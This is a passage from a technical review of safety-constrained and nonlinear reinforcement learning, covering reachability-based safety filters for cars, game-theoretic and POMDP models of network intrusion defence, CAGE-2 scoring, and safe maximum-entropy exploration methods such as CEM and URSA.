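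Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, went further and trained one network for many tracks and levels of grip. Their filter also avoids the quadrotor's rapid switching. It picks the command closest to the driver's that keeps V from falling faster than three times V per second. In the braking example, this rule would begin to slow a car travelling at a steady 12 m/s when V reached 4, 16 metres from the wall, and then brake harder as V fell.

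The researchers asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor on a dry, closed test course. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time while the car was moving, and often steered the opposite way. The car reached 20.8 m/s and cornered at close to 1 g. Its centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, but the filter did not check whether the car's corners did.

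In their simulations, whether the car stayed in the corridor depended heavily on the friction coefficient given to the filter. The car stayed in when the coefficient was correct or off by no more than about 0.1. The table gives the share of runs in which it left.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
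| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Assuming too much grip was much more dangerous on the slippery surface, as one would expect, but assuming too little also led to failures. In the braking example, assuming too little grip only makes the car stop early. In a fast corner, it can produce steering and braking that do not suit the real tyres, and the car leaves the corridor. The real car never faced errors this large, because Sahin and colleagues kept the assumed grip value between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface they measured at 0.92. They call their learned safe set "uncertified".

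None of these tests included other traffic. Reachability can treat another road user as the opponent in the game, but a car swerving at 4 m/s² can cross a two-metre gap in one second. A filter that guarded against every possible swerve might find no safe state at normal speed on a narrow two-way road. Engineers would then have to assume that other drivers stay within certain limits, and the guarantee would hold only while they did.

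## Defending computer networks against intruders

Computer networks have opponents who can watch the defences and change their plans. For cybersecurity, Ying and colleagues cite *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which concerns an opponent whose aim the defender does not know. In the paper's examples, an attacker who wants money may look for payment details, while one who wants to cause disruption may head for a computer that controls machinery. A defender who knew the aim could concentrate on the right part of the network.

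Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The expert drivers in apprenticeship learning demonstrated willingly, but an attacker who knows the defender is watching may act to mislead. Zhang and colleagues compare such deception to Operation Fortitude, which the Allies used to mislead Germany about where the 1944 invasion of France would land.

### A game with a hidden aim

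The model is a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The state s records which parts of the network the attacker has reached. At each step, the attacker chooses an action a and the defender simultaneously chooses an action d. Both then see the two actions and the new state s′. The attacker receives a reward R(s,a,d,s′;θ), where θ represents the attacker's aim, and the defender loses the same amount. The attacker maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards, and the defender minimises it.

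At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the attacker learns its value. Neither player sees the rewards during the game, because the defender could otherwise work out the attacker's aim from its own losses.

The defender can still learn from what the attacker does. Let b(θ) be the probability that the aim is θ, given everything so far. After the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

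b′(θ) = π(a|s,θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a|s,θ′) b(θ′)

where π(a|s,θ) is the probability that an attacker with aim θ would take that action, and the sum runs over all possible aims θ′.

Suppose an attacker is after either payment details or machinery, each with probability 0.5. An attacker after payment details moves towards the payment server with probability 0.8, and one after machinery does so with probability 0.3. If the attacker makes this move, the probability that it is after payment details rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15) ≈ 0.73. A second move of the same kind raises it to about 0.88.

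An attacker can prevent this by behaving the same way whatever its aim, which leaves the probability at 0.5, but it then spends much of its time on moves that do not serve its aim. To benefit from its secret, the attacker eventually has to act on it, which reveals at least part of the secret.

### Why simple inference is not enough

The update requires π(a|s,θ), the attacker's strategy, which the defender does not know. An example by Zhang and colleagues shows why this matters, although they use it for another purpose. A thief and a guard each choose twice between a museum and a gallery. To this thief, a theft is worth 2/3 in the museum and 1/3 in the gallery, and half as much if the guard has chosen the same place.

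One guard has studied the records of an earlier thief who preferred the gallery, and therefore stands in the gallery both times. The thief goes to the museum twice and earns 4/3. A second guard has no records and tosses a coin to decide where to stand the first time. The thief goes to the museum and earns 1/2 on average. This guard sees the thief's choice and stands in the museum the second time, and the thief earns 1/3. The thief's average total is 5/6, well below the 4/3 earned against the first guard.

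The second guard's advantage depends on the records being wrong. With accurate records, the first guard would have stood in the museum both times and limited the thief to 2/3, less than the 5/6 that the second guard allowed. The second guard is also easy to fool. If the thief goes to the gallery first, it earns only 1/4 on average, but the guard then protects the gallery and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. This is more than the thief gets by acting openly. A good defender therefore has to allow for deception when it interprets each move.

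### The primal and dual games

Zhang and colleagues solve the game from each side separately. The attacker's side is the primal game. The attacker knows its own strategy, so it can calculate b, which is what an observer who also knew the strategy would believe. The value of the game satisfies

v(s,b) = max over π_A of min over π_D of { expected reward now + γ × expected v(s′,b′) }

where π_A and π_D are the two players' strategies for the current step. The change from b to b′ represents the price of giving information away, since an action that pays well now may lead to a belief that helps the defender later.

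The defender cannot calculate b, so it uses an artificial version of the game called the dual game. In this version, the attacker chooses its own aim θ at the start and receives a bonus ζ(θ), which may be negative. If ζ(θ) = −5, the attacker gains overall only if it can earn more than 5 by pursuing that aim. The defender looks for the strategy that minimizes the attacker's best possible total. After each step, the defender replaces ζ with a new list of bonuses that depends only on the attacker's action and the new state, both of which it can see. The defender's equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game, by an earlier theorem in game theory.

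Both b and ζ can take infinitely many values, so solving the game exactly is infeasible. The approximate algorithm stores the value of the game at a limited number of points and interpolates between them. At each point, it improves the stored value by solving a linear program that covers one step ahead. After several rounds, it adds the new beliefs and bonuses that these solutions lead to, then starts again.

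### Results on simulated networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on random networks with 6 to 10 nodes, using 20 networks of each size. Each node is a condition the attacker may have achieved, and each link is a step that succeeds with probability 0.8 unless the defender blocks it. There were ten possible aims. The largest networks had 64 states and 676 actions for each player.

The comparison method first infers the attacker's aim from records of past attacks and then treats it as known. The attacker earned less on average against the new method. But as in the museum example, the aim in the records generally differed from the true one. The experiment shows that a defender who keeps learning does better than one with out-of-date information, but not how the two compare when the records are accurate. Out-of-date information is a realistic case because attackers and networks change.

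### A discounted sum without a safety limit

For each aim, the attacker's payoff is an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. If the attacker's strategy were fixed, the defender's expected loss would be linear in the occupancy measure λ, provided the state included the hidden aim and what the defender had seen so far. The task is difficult because the defender does not know the reward and the attacker responds to the defender. Neither difficulty requires a nonlinear function of λ.

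Suppose the attacker's behaviour were fixed, but the defender had no starting probabilities for the attacker's aims and wanted to do as well as possible under the worst one. Its objective would then be the minimum of several linear functions, which is concave. Zhang and colleagues average over the aims instead, so their objective is linear.

Their paper imposes no separate safety constraint either. The constraints in its linear programs only make the probabilities add up and account for the opponent's best reply. The paper adds a penalty for defensive actions to the damage from the attack. If blocking a link cuts off customers, the defender weighs that against the expected damage, with no limit on how long customers may go without service. The paper therefore supports the claim by Ying and colleagues less well than the tax system and the quadrotor do, since those at least had explicit limits.

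### When to recover a machine

Kim Hammar of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and several colleagues have worked on defences in which such limits appear more naturally. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, divides the problem of keeping a service running despite intrusions into two levels of control. The service runs on several machines, called replicas, that do the same job. One level controls when to recover a replica, for example by restarting it from a clean copy of its software, and the other controls how many replicas to run.

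In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) model recovery as a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see the state and must infer it from signals. Each replica is either safe or compromised, and the operator sees only security alerts, which also occur in normal operation. The operator uses Bayes' rule to track the probability b that a replica is compromised. If b is 20% and the latest alerts are four times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, b rises to 50%.

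Let x be 1 if a replica is compromised and 0 if it is safe, and let u be 1 if the operator recovers it and 0 if not. The cost of each step is

w x (1 − u) + u (1 − x)

so leaving a compromised replica alone costs w, recovering a safe one costs 1, and the other two combinations cost nothing. Considering only the current step, waiting has an expected cost of wb and recovering one of 1 − b. The operator should recover the replica when b exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 2, this threshold is one third. In some of their simulations, Hammar and colleagues give the fourth replica a weight of 8, which lowers its threshold to one ninth. The choice of w is thus also a choice of how much suspicion justifies an interruption.

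Looking further ahead changes the threshold, but for a single replica the best policy still has this form if recovery always leaves the replica safe at the next step. The cost of recovering now and acting optimally afterwards is then linear in b. The lowest achievable cost is concave in b, because extra information about the replica cannot raise it on average. It never exceeds the cost of recovering now, so the values of b where the two are equal, and recovery is optimal, form a single interval. Recovery is clearly best at b = 1, so this interval runs from some threshold up to 1.

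The problem is harder with several replicas because, in the model, a replica is more likely to be compromised if its neighbours have been. Hammar and colleagues first compute an approximate policy on a coarse grid of beliefs. At each step, the program then simulates the consequences of each possible decision and picks the one with the lowest expected cost.

### Eight replicas under attack

They tested this method on eight replicas running on real servers in a laboratory, with each step lasting 30 seconds. To estimate how many alerts to expect, they recorded 24,386 steps with and without attacks. They compared the method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning method, and with recovering the replicas at every fifth step. In a second test, background programs started after 200 steps and changed the pattern of alerts.

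| Policy | Cost, unchanged system | Cost, changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery every fifth step | 168.1 | 168.1 |
| Rough policy alone | 106.0 | 114.5 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Rough policy with simulation | 20.1 | 20.9 |

Before the system changed, PPO did as well as the new method on average, but its results varied much more between training runs. After the change, the new method adapted within 19 seconds, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining. The new method can adapt this quickly only if it has an up-to-date model of the system, which someone has to estimate first. Taking 19 seconds also leaves little spare time in a 30-second step.

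### Limiting the time to recovery

Hammar and colleagues found that the average time between a compromise and the start of recovery was shortest for PPO and their own method. But the model sets no limit on this time. A long delay only adds to the cost, and a replica whose intruder causes few alerts could stay compromised for a long time.

The periodic policy does ensure that no replica stays compromised for more than five steps, or two and a half minutes, whatever the alerts show. However, its average time to recovery was high, and it interrupted the replicas far more often. An operator who cares about the worst case may still prefer it.

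The two approaches can be combined. Suppose the operator wants no compromise to last longer than 20 steps. Because the operator cannot see when a compromise begins, the only sure way is to recover every replica at least once every 20 steps, in addition to any recoveries that the alerts prompt. The model can include this rule by adding a counter to each replica's state and forbidding the operator to wait once the counter reaches 20. This is a hard constraint that an ordinary constrained MDP can handle, like New York's rule against a levy without a warrant. The best threshold may then vary with the counter, since an early recovery gains less when a scheduled one is due soon.

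### How many replicas to run

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for developing defences of this kind. The platform builds a virtual copy of a network, runs attacks on the copy to collect data, and uses the data to fit a simpler model in which a program can learn quickly. It then tests the learned policy on the virtual copy.

One of the four tasks on the platform is to decide when to add a replica. The state is the expected number of healthy replicas, and the action aₜ is 1 if the operator adds one at step t and 0 otherwise. The goal is to

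minimise the long-run average of aₜ, subject to T ≥ ε

where T is the share of time for which the service is available and ε is the required minimum. A requirement of 99.9% allows about 8.8 hours of disruption a year (Hammar gives 8.4). This is a constrained MDP, with an average over the long run in place of a discounted sum. Availability is the total share of time spent in states where the service works, so the constraint is linear.

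To illustrate the requirement with a simpler example, suppose the operator pays for each replica it runs, each replica is healthy 90% of the time independently of the others, and the service works as long as at least one is healthy.

| Replicas | Availability | Disruption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 88 hours |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5 minutes |

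If the availability requirement is 99.95%, three replicas are too few and four are more than enough. Running four replicas 56% of the time and three otherwise meets the requirement with the fewest replicas on average, 3.56. In a full model, the natural policy adds a replica whenever the number of healthy ones falls to a certain level. The best policy under an availability requirement may have to mix two such levels, for example by always adding a replica when two are healthy and adding one with some probability when three are.

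Suppose instead that the operator has no requirement and earns W times the availability, minus 1 for each replica. The fourth replica raises availability by 0.0009, so it is worth running if W is above 1/0.0009 ≈ 1,111. The same calculation gives thresholds of 111 for the third replica and 11,111 for the fifth. Any weight between 111 and 1,111 therefore leads to three replicas, and raising the weight tenfold may add only one. At about 1,111 the operator is indifferent between three and four, so no weight makes the mix that meets the requirement with the fewest replicas on average the only best choice. Stating the requirement directly avoids this problem.

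The requirement is still only an average, so good months can offset a bad one. Meeting it also depends on the model being accurate. If replicas are healthy only 85% of the time, three replicas give 99.66% availability, or about 30 hours of disruption a year instead of 8.8. If one weakness affects every replica, they fail together and extra copies help much less. CSLE reduces this danger by choosing each new replica's software at random from eight configurations.

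Hammar trained replication policies with PPO, both against an attacker with a fixed strategy and against one that adapts. In both cases the policies performed almost as well on the virtual copy as in the simulation used for training. Hammar did not test them on a live system, for safety and operational reasons, and the paper's theory gives little assurance that they would perform as well there. One theorem limits how far performance can fall short when the model is wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and errors in the transition probabilities that add up to 0.01, this limit is 99, almost as large as the maximum possible cumulative reward of 100.

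Hammar calls the theorem conservative, and in a test on another of the platform's tasks, deciding when to block network traffic, the learned policy was much less sensitive to such errors. That task and the remaining two, recovery and dividing a network into zones, combine service and security in one weighted sum and have no explicit availability requirement.

### One score for security and service

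CAGE-2 (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation Challenge 2), the most widely used test for automated network defence, also relies on a weighted sum. Researchers have entered more than 35 methods in the challenge. It simulates a small company network in which a defender protects a server that runs the company's operations. The defender can examine a machine, set up a decoy service, remove malicious software or restore the machine to a safe state, though restoring it interrupts its work.

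*Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) reconstructs CAGE-2's scoring rules from its documentation and source code. The network has 11 machines, and penalties are summed over all steps without discounting.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Restoring a machine | 1 |
| Each step with an intruder on an employee's machine | 0.1 |
| Each step with an intruder on any other machine | 1 |
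| Each step with the operations server interrupted | 10 extra |

These weights determine when the defender should act. Ignoring the risk that the intruder spreads to other machines, restoring an employee's machine increases total reward only if the intruder would otherwise stay for more than ten steps, so it is never worthwhile in the last ten steps of a run. If the penalty for restoring were 2 instead of 1, this threshold would rise to 20 steps. On most other machines, it would rise from one step to two.

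Defenders can also reach the same total score in different ways. A score of 13 could mean that a defender restored 13 machines and allowed no lasting intrusion, or that it restored none and left intruders on employees' machines for a total of 130 steps. A company with strict availability requirements would prefer the second defender, while one with confidential data on its employees' machines would prefer the first. A constrained MDP could distinguish between the two defenders by minimising intrusion while allowing, say, an average of five restorations per run.

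Recent work has improved the score under the existing weights. Le and Stadler's method keeps a sample of network states that could have produced the alerts so far, picks one at random and passes it to a neural network trained with PPO. In runs of 100 steps against an attacker that heads straight for the operations server, its average penalty was 12.8, compared with 13.8 for CARDIFF, the leading method on the official ranking. This difference is small relative to the variation between runs. The gap was much clearer against an attacker that explores the network first, at 11.6 compared with 16.6.

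Hammar and colleagues also tried their recovery method on CAGE-2. Against the direct attacker, its penalty was 13.2, about the same as for CARDIFF and a specialised search method called C-POMCP. The researchers then made all the decoys useless after step 20, as if the attacker had learned to recognise them. The penalty rose to 37.9 for their method, 38.7 for C-POMCP and 56.5 for the better of two versions of CARDIFF.

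All of these defenders face attackers that follow a fixed script. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker deceive the defender, but only on networks far smaller than CAGE-2, which has more than 10⁴⁷ states in Hammar and colleagues' model.

### Protecting an industrial plant

A defensive action can itself be dangerous in industrial control systems, which use equipment called operational technology (OT) to run physical processes. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) study a plant with two water tanks and three computers that operators use to supervise the tanks. The defender sees only the amount of network traffic, and can reset one computer, one tank process or everything at once.

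The penalty is 10 for each step with a tampered tank and up to 3.5 for each step with a compromised computer, depending on how far the attacker has got. Resetting a computer carries a penalty of 2, and resetting a tank process carries a penalty of 3. A simple comparison policy resets a tank process when the expected penalty for tampering exceeds that for the reset, which happens once the probability of tampering passes 30%. If the reset penalty were 6, the threshold would be 60%. Le and Stadler set the tampering penalty high to prioritize the safety of the physical process.

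Their best method again estimates the hidden state from a sample of possibilities and trains with PPO. In simulation, it beat the simple policy against all three types of attacker. On a virtual copy of the plant, its costs were close to those of a defender that could see everything the attacker did.

Le and Stadler list the lack of operational safety constraints among the main limitations of their work, and plan to add them in tests with an industrial partner. Their current model lets the defender reset all three computers and both tank processes at any time for a penalty of 12, little more than the penalty for one step with a tampered tank. If the plant must never lose control of both tanks at once, the designer has to forbid that action, because the defender will sometimes choose it under any finite penalty.

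## State marginal matching and safe exploration

Ying and colleagues also count state marginal matching among the tasks that go beyond cumulative reward. The agent has no expert to copy and no reward to maximize. A designer chooses what share of its time the agent should spend in each state, and the agent learns a policy that produces those shares. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) proposed this as a way for robots to explore before they have a task.

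The right shares depend on what the robot may have to do later. Suppose it must find an object that is in room A with probability 90% and in room B with probability 10%, searching one room per episode. If it searches A in 90% of episodes, it needs 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 episodes on average, the same as if it split its time evenly. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, the shares should be proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. Here that means 75% and 25%, which lowers the average to 1.6 episodes. But a robot that remembered where it had looked would search A and then B, and would need only 1.1 episodes on average. Its task would be an ordinary MDP, with a penalty for each episode and a state that lists the rooms already searched. State marginal matching therefore makes most sense when the robot has no such memory, or when nobody can say what the later tasks will be.

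### The Kullback–Leibler objective

Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, which is the sum of λ(s,a) over all actions. (Lee and colleagues use a plain average over an episode of fixed length instead of a discounted share.) Let p\*(s) be the target share. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(d‖p\*) = Σₛ d(s) log[ d(s)/p\*(s) ]

This is zero if the shares match the target and positive otherwise. Minimising it is the same as maximising

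Σₛ d(s) log p\*(s) − Σₛ d(s) log d(s)

The first term is highest when the agent spends all its time in the state with the largest target share. The second term, with its minus sign, is the entropy of d, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state.

The table shows both terms for a robot with three rooms and a target of 50% in A, 25% in B and 25% in C, using logarithms to base 2.

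| Time in A, B and C | Target term | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | −1.75 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| One third each | −1.667 | 1.585 | −0.082 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the last policy reaches zero. With the target term alone, the robot would never leave A.

### A reward that changes with the policy

The objective looks like an average reward, with r(s) = log p\*(s) − log d(s). For the robot that spends 25%, 25% and 50% of its time in the three rooms, this reward is +1 in A, 0 in B and −1 in C, which is correct in sign because the robot visits A too little and C too much. But a learning program that maximised these fixed rewards would keep the robot in A forever. The reward in A would then fall to −1, and the rewards in B and C would grow without limit as their shares approached zero. If the robot matched the target, all three rewards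 would be zero, and every policy would score the same.

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

which gives the value of a state as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. It works because the reward in a state is the same whatever the agent does at other times. Here, the reward for entering A depends on how often the policy enters A in the whole episode, so a program cannot calculate values one step at a time. As Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, put it, entropy lacks the additive structure that such methods need.

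A robot that always stays in A has zero entropy, as does one that always stays in B. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between these two policies has an entropy of 1, whereas any cumulative reward would give it the average of the two policies' values. The objective is concave in λ, so it fits the framework of Ying and colleagues but not an ordinary MDP.

### Fitting, training and averaging

Lee and colleagues get around the changing reward by holding it fixed for one round at a time.

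1. The program fits a density model q(s), an estimate of how often each state occurs, to all the states visited so far.
2. It trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the fixed reward log p\*(s) − log q(s).
3. It runs the new policy, adds the states visited to the record and returns to step 1.
4. At the end it keeps all the policies. The agent picks one at random at the start of each episode.

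Suppose the three-room robot has spent one episode in A, one in B and two in C. The rewards for A, B and C are +1, 0 and −1, so the next policy stays in A. The record is now 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, and A and B tie for the highest reward. After three more rounds, the record contains four episodes in A, two in B and two in C, which is exactly the target. As with Abbeel and Ng's mixture of drivers, the runs match the target on average, but no single run does.

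The averaging is essential because if the program fitted q only to the latest policy, the robot would run to whichever room it had just neglected, then back again. Lee and colleagues observed this in a small grid world, where the policy swung between the left and right halves. They treat the problem as a game between the policy and the density model. In fictitious play, each side responds to the other's whole history, which makes such a game converge.

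A collection of policies is less useful for a robot that runs continuously, because it never starts a new episode and so has no point at which to switch policies. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) make this objection in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* and train a single policy instead.

### A robot arm, a knob and some hallways

In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to push a block around a table. The target distribution was uniform across the table and gave little weight to states where the block had fallen off. Lee and colleagues compared their method with three exploration methods, an imitation method and soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages random actions. After a million training steps, their method had spread its visits at least as evenly as any other. They concede this comparison is somewhat unfair,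 because it measures the quantity their method maximises.

A better test is whether the exploration helps with a later task. When the arm had to find an unknown goal position, the new method's success rate was 20% higher than that of the next best method, which rewards the agent for surprising outcomes. The new method needed a quarter as many episodes to reach the same success rate as the other method. Without averaging over past policies, it did no better than the other method.

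The second robot was a real three-fingered hand that turns a knob, and the target weighted all angles equally. After training in simulation, state marginal matching turned the knob further in both directions than the other methods. Its lead over SAC was statistically significant, though only narrowly for the total number of turns (p = 0.046). It also covered a wider range of angles than SAC when both trained directly on the hardware for about nine hours.

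In a third test, a simulated agent started at the centre of several long hallways. The new method reached the end of about 60% of the hallways, while SAC rarely reached the end of more than 20%. Random actions cover ground slowly. A walker who steps forwards or backwards at random needs 2,500 steps on average to get 50 steps from the start.

These results show good coverage, but the method is supposed to match any target distribution. Lee and colleagues tested this with a target in which the block is on the left half of the table more often than the right. Their method came within half of SAC's distance from the target, about as close as a simpler method that counts visits, and no method matched the target exactly. In their own experiments, Mutti and colleagues could not get the method to perform clearly better than a random policy.

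### Maximum-entropy exploration

If the target gives every state the same weight, log p\*(s) is a constant and only the entropy matters. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) had already studied this case, along with other concave functions of d, in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. Their algorithm also alternates between estimating the shares and training a policy on a reward that is higher in rarer states. It adds each new policy, with a small weight, to a mixture, and they prove the mixture's entropy approaches the maximum. In preliminary tests on a pendulum, a car in a valley and a simulated four-legged "ant", the mixtures covered more states than random actions.

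Mixing whole policies helps because entropy is concave in the state distribution d but not in the policy. Suppose a robot turns left or right twice and ends in room A after two lefts, room C after two rights and room B otherwise. One policy turns left first with probability 2/3. After a left it turns left again half the time, and after a right it always turns right. It reaches each room with probability 1/3, and so does the same policy with left and right swapped. But averaging the two policies' turn probabilities gives a policy that reaches A, B and C with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. If the robot instead tosses a coin before each run to choose one of the two original policies, it still reaches all three rooms equally often.

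Estimating d is hard when a state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. Mutti and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance from each visited state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others. Larger distances mean the visits are more spread out, and so give a higher estimate of entropy. Their method, MEPOL, adjusts a single policy to increase this estimate.

### Visiting everything includes visiting danger

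A maximum-entropy agent tries to spend equal time in every state, including dangerous ones such as the bottom of a staircase. Mutti and colleagues exclude dangerous states by assuming that, under any policy, the agent can keep returning to every state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, had pointed out that most physical systems do not satisfy such an assumption, since a robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, cannot return to any other state.

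They instead require that the robot can get home with at least a chosen probability whenever someone recalls it. A list of forbidden states would not achieve this, because safety also depends on how often the robot takes a risk. If crossing a slope has a 1% chance of breaking the robot, its chance of getting home falls from 99% with one crossing to 37% with a hundred.

Checking this requirement exactly is intractable in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter one that is easier to compute. Their agent earns a bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain. If the agent's current knowledge is held fixed, both the bonus and the safety requirement are sums over steps, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. They solve it as a linear program over the occupancy measure. After each step, the agent updates its knowledge and solves the problem again. In tests that included simulated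 Martian terrain, it explored better than agents without the safety limit.

Safe exploration therefore does not always need a nonlinear objective. However, a bonus for the unknown disappears once the agent has learned everything, so the final policy is no longer rewarded for exploring. Lee and colleagues want a policy that still explores after training, ready for the next task.

### A low target or a cost limit

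Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states a small share of the target distribution. If room C is dangerous, for example, the designer could set a target of 49.5% for A, 49.5% for B and 1% for C. The alternative is to maximise entropy with an explicit limit of 1% on the time in C.

| Time in A, B and C | Mismatch with the target | Within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5%, 49.5%, 1% | 0 | Yes |
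| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.0145 | Yes |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.0056 | No |

Under the low target, the robot that spends 2% of its time in danger scores better than the one that never goes there, because the objective penalises a robot for spending less time in danger than the target share. The low target also doesn't guarantee that the robot stays below 1%, because a robot that cannot match the target exactly will accept extra time in C if that improves the match elsewhere. Setting the share to zero makes the mismatch infinite for any policy that ever enters C, so if the robot cannot rule out entering C by accident, every policy scores equally badly.

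With the explicit limit, the best policy in this example is also 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, because more time in C raises entropy, so the robot uses its whole allowance. But if the robot cannot explore well within the limit, it has to explore less. Even with a limit of zero, the objective still ranks the policies that satisfy it. The limit is linear in λ, so only the objective takes the problem outside the classical constrained MDP.

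Like other limits on averages, it still allows an occasional bad episode. Neither approach alone keeps the robot out of danger while it learns.

### Yang and Spaan's constrained entropy maximisation

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, put the explicit limit into practice. Their problem is to

maximise the entropy of d, subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ B

where cₜ is the cost at step t, T is the length of an episode and B is the budget. They do not discount the costs, because many real limits are totals. An electric car cannot discount the charge that it uses later in a journey.

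Constrained entropy maximisation (CEM) is a primal-dual algorithm. In each round, it runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and compares the average cost with the budget. It then changes the Lagrange multiplier μ by a small multiple of the difference, but never lets it fall below zero. With a budget of 25, an average cost of 40 and a multiple of 0.01, μ rises by 0.15. If the average then falls to 20, μ drops by 0.05. After updating μ, CEM adjusts the policy to raise the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate minus μ times the cost. It takes only small steps because the data come from the old policy and soon become misleading as the policy changes.

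The policy update uses discounted costs because totals over long episodes are noisy. The update of the multiplier μ uses the actual totals, so μ keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the true budget. Yang and Spaan show that substituting discounted costs for totals is approximately valid when episodes are much longer than 1/(1−γ) steps.

CEM was tested on five simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In the simplest, an agent moves around a square with a hazard in the middle. Two others are versions of mountain car and cart-pole, with a limit on how far the car or cart may go. In PointGoal and CarButton, which come from the Safety Gym test suite, a robot moves among obstacles. Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, and the agent receives no reward for any task.

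| Method | What it maximises | Safety | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | Entropy of states | Broke the limit | Strong in all five tasks |
| SAC with a cost limit | Entropy of actions | Met the limit | Weak in three tasks |
| The same, with a bonus for new states | Entropy of actions plus bonus | Met the limit | Somewhat better, still weak in the same three |
| CEM | Entropy of states | Met the limit by the end of training | Strong |

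Yang and Spaan plot the costs and entropies as curves and do not tabulate them. Maps of the visited states in the three simpler tasks support their interpretation. The maps show that MEPOL's agent covered both safe and unsafe areas, the SAC agents left much of the safe area unexplored, and CEM's agent covered most of the safe area.

Yang and Spaan then used the learned policies as guides for agents with a task in PointGoal and CarButton. The MEPOL guide helped the new agent earn rewards quickly but did not make it noticeably safer than an agent without a guide. An overly cautious SAC guide kept the agent safe, but the agent earned less than it would have without a guide. With the CEM guide, the agent learned quickly and safely. Part of the safety difference comes from the set-up, because the new agent could hand control to the guide when it got into trouble, except with the unsafe MEPOL guide,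 for which they switched this off.

The guide itself has to learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train such guides in a controlled environment where unsafe actions do no harm, and forbid violations only once the real task begins. A simulator can serve as this environment if its dangers resemble the real ones.

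### Recent experiments

Most newer systems combine exploration with an ordinary task. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) trained teams of up to ten simulated rovers with a limit on collisions and a bonus for unfamiliar observations. These teams did their job about as well as teams without a limit, with half as many collisions. Under a strict limit, teams that received a bonus for random actions did worst. In some other tasks, teams with a limit but no bonus for unfamiliar observations learned to avoid collisions by standing still.

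*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) applies safe exploration to a real four-legged robot. Its system, URSA, learns a large repertoire of gaits from five hours of real movement. It describes a gait by its average features, such as the share of time each foot is on the ground. For each target z in the repertoire, the robot maximises its cumulative reward while keeping its average features within a distance δ of z and its expected discounted safety cost at or below zero. The cost is positive only when the robot is in an unsafe posture.

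The distance limit is convex but not linear in λ, so this is a convex constrained MDP on a physical robot. It has the same form as Ying and colleagues' example of an agent that maximises reward while staying close to a known policy. However, the robot still earned a reward for moving forward, so it was not exploring without a task. The safety limit applies to a sum, so safe steps with a negative cost could offset a fall.

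In simulation, URSA's gaits covered a range of joint angles four times as wide as those of two comparison methods. This variety helped when the researchers disabled joints or legs, because the robot could search its repertoire for a gait that still worked. URSA did best in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones, though with only two runs for each real scenario. When whole legs failed in simulation, a method with eight nearly optimal gaits did better than URSA.

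*Guardian* (2025) uses a stricter, hard safety constraint. An external rule marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden, and the agent chooses only among the allowed ones. However, the agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its actions, which does not ensure that it visits many states.

Wolf and colleagues return to pure exploration and maximise the entropy of state-action pairs under any convex limit, either on a cost or on the distance from an expert's occupancy measure. They describe earlier methods such as CEM as heuristic. Their own method replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, and they prove that it converges. They test it in a grid world and on two simulated control tasks.

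None of these experiments involved road traffic, a computer network or a financial system. The robot in CarButton is a simulated car, but its task is to press a button. The experiments give good reasons to use a concave objective with safety limits in robotics, but they do not show that Ying and colleagues' three fields need one.

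## The convex constrained formulation and its algorithms

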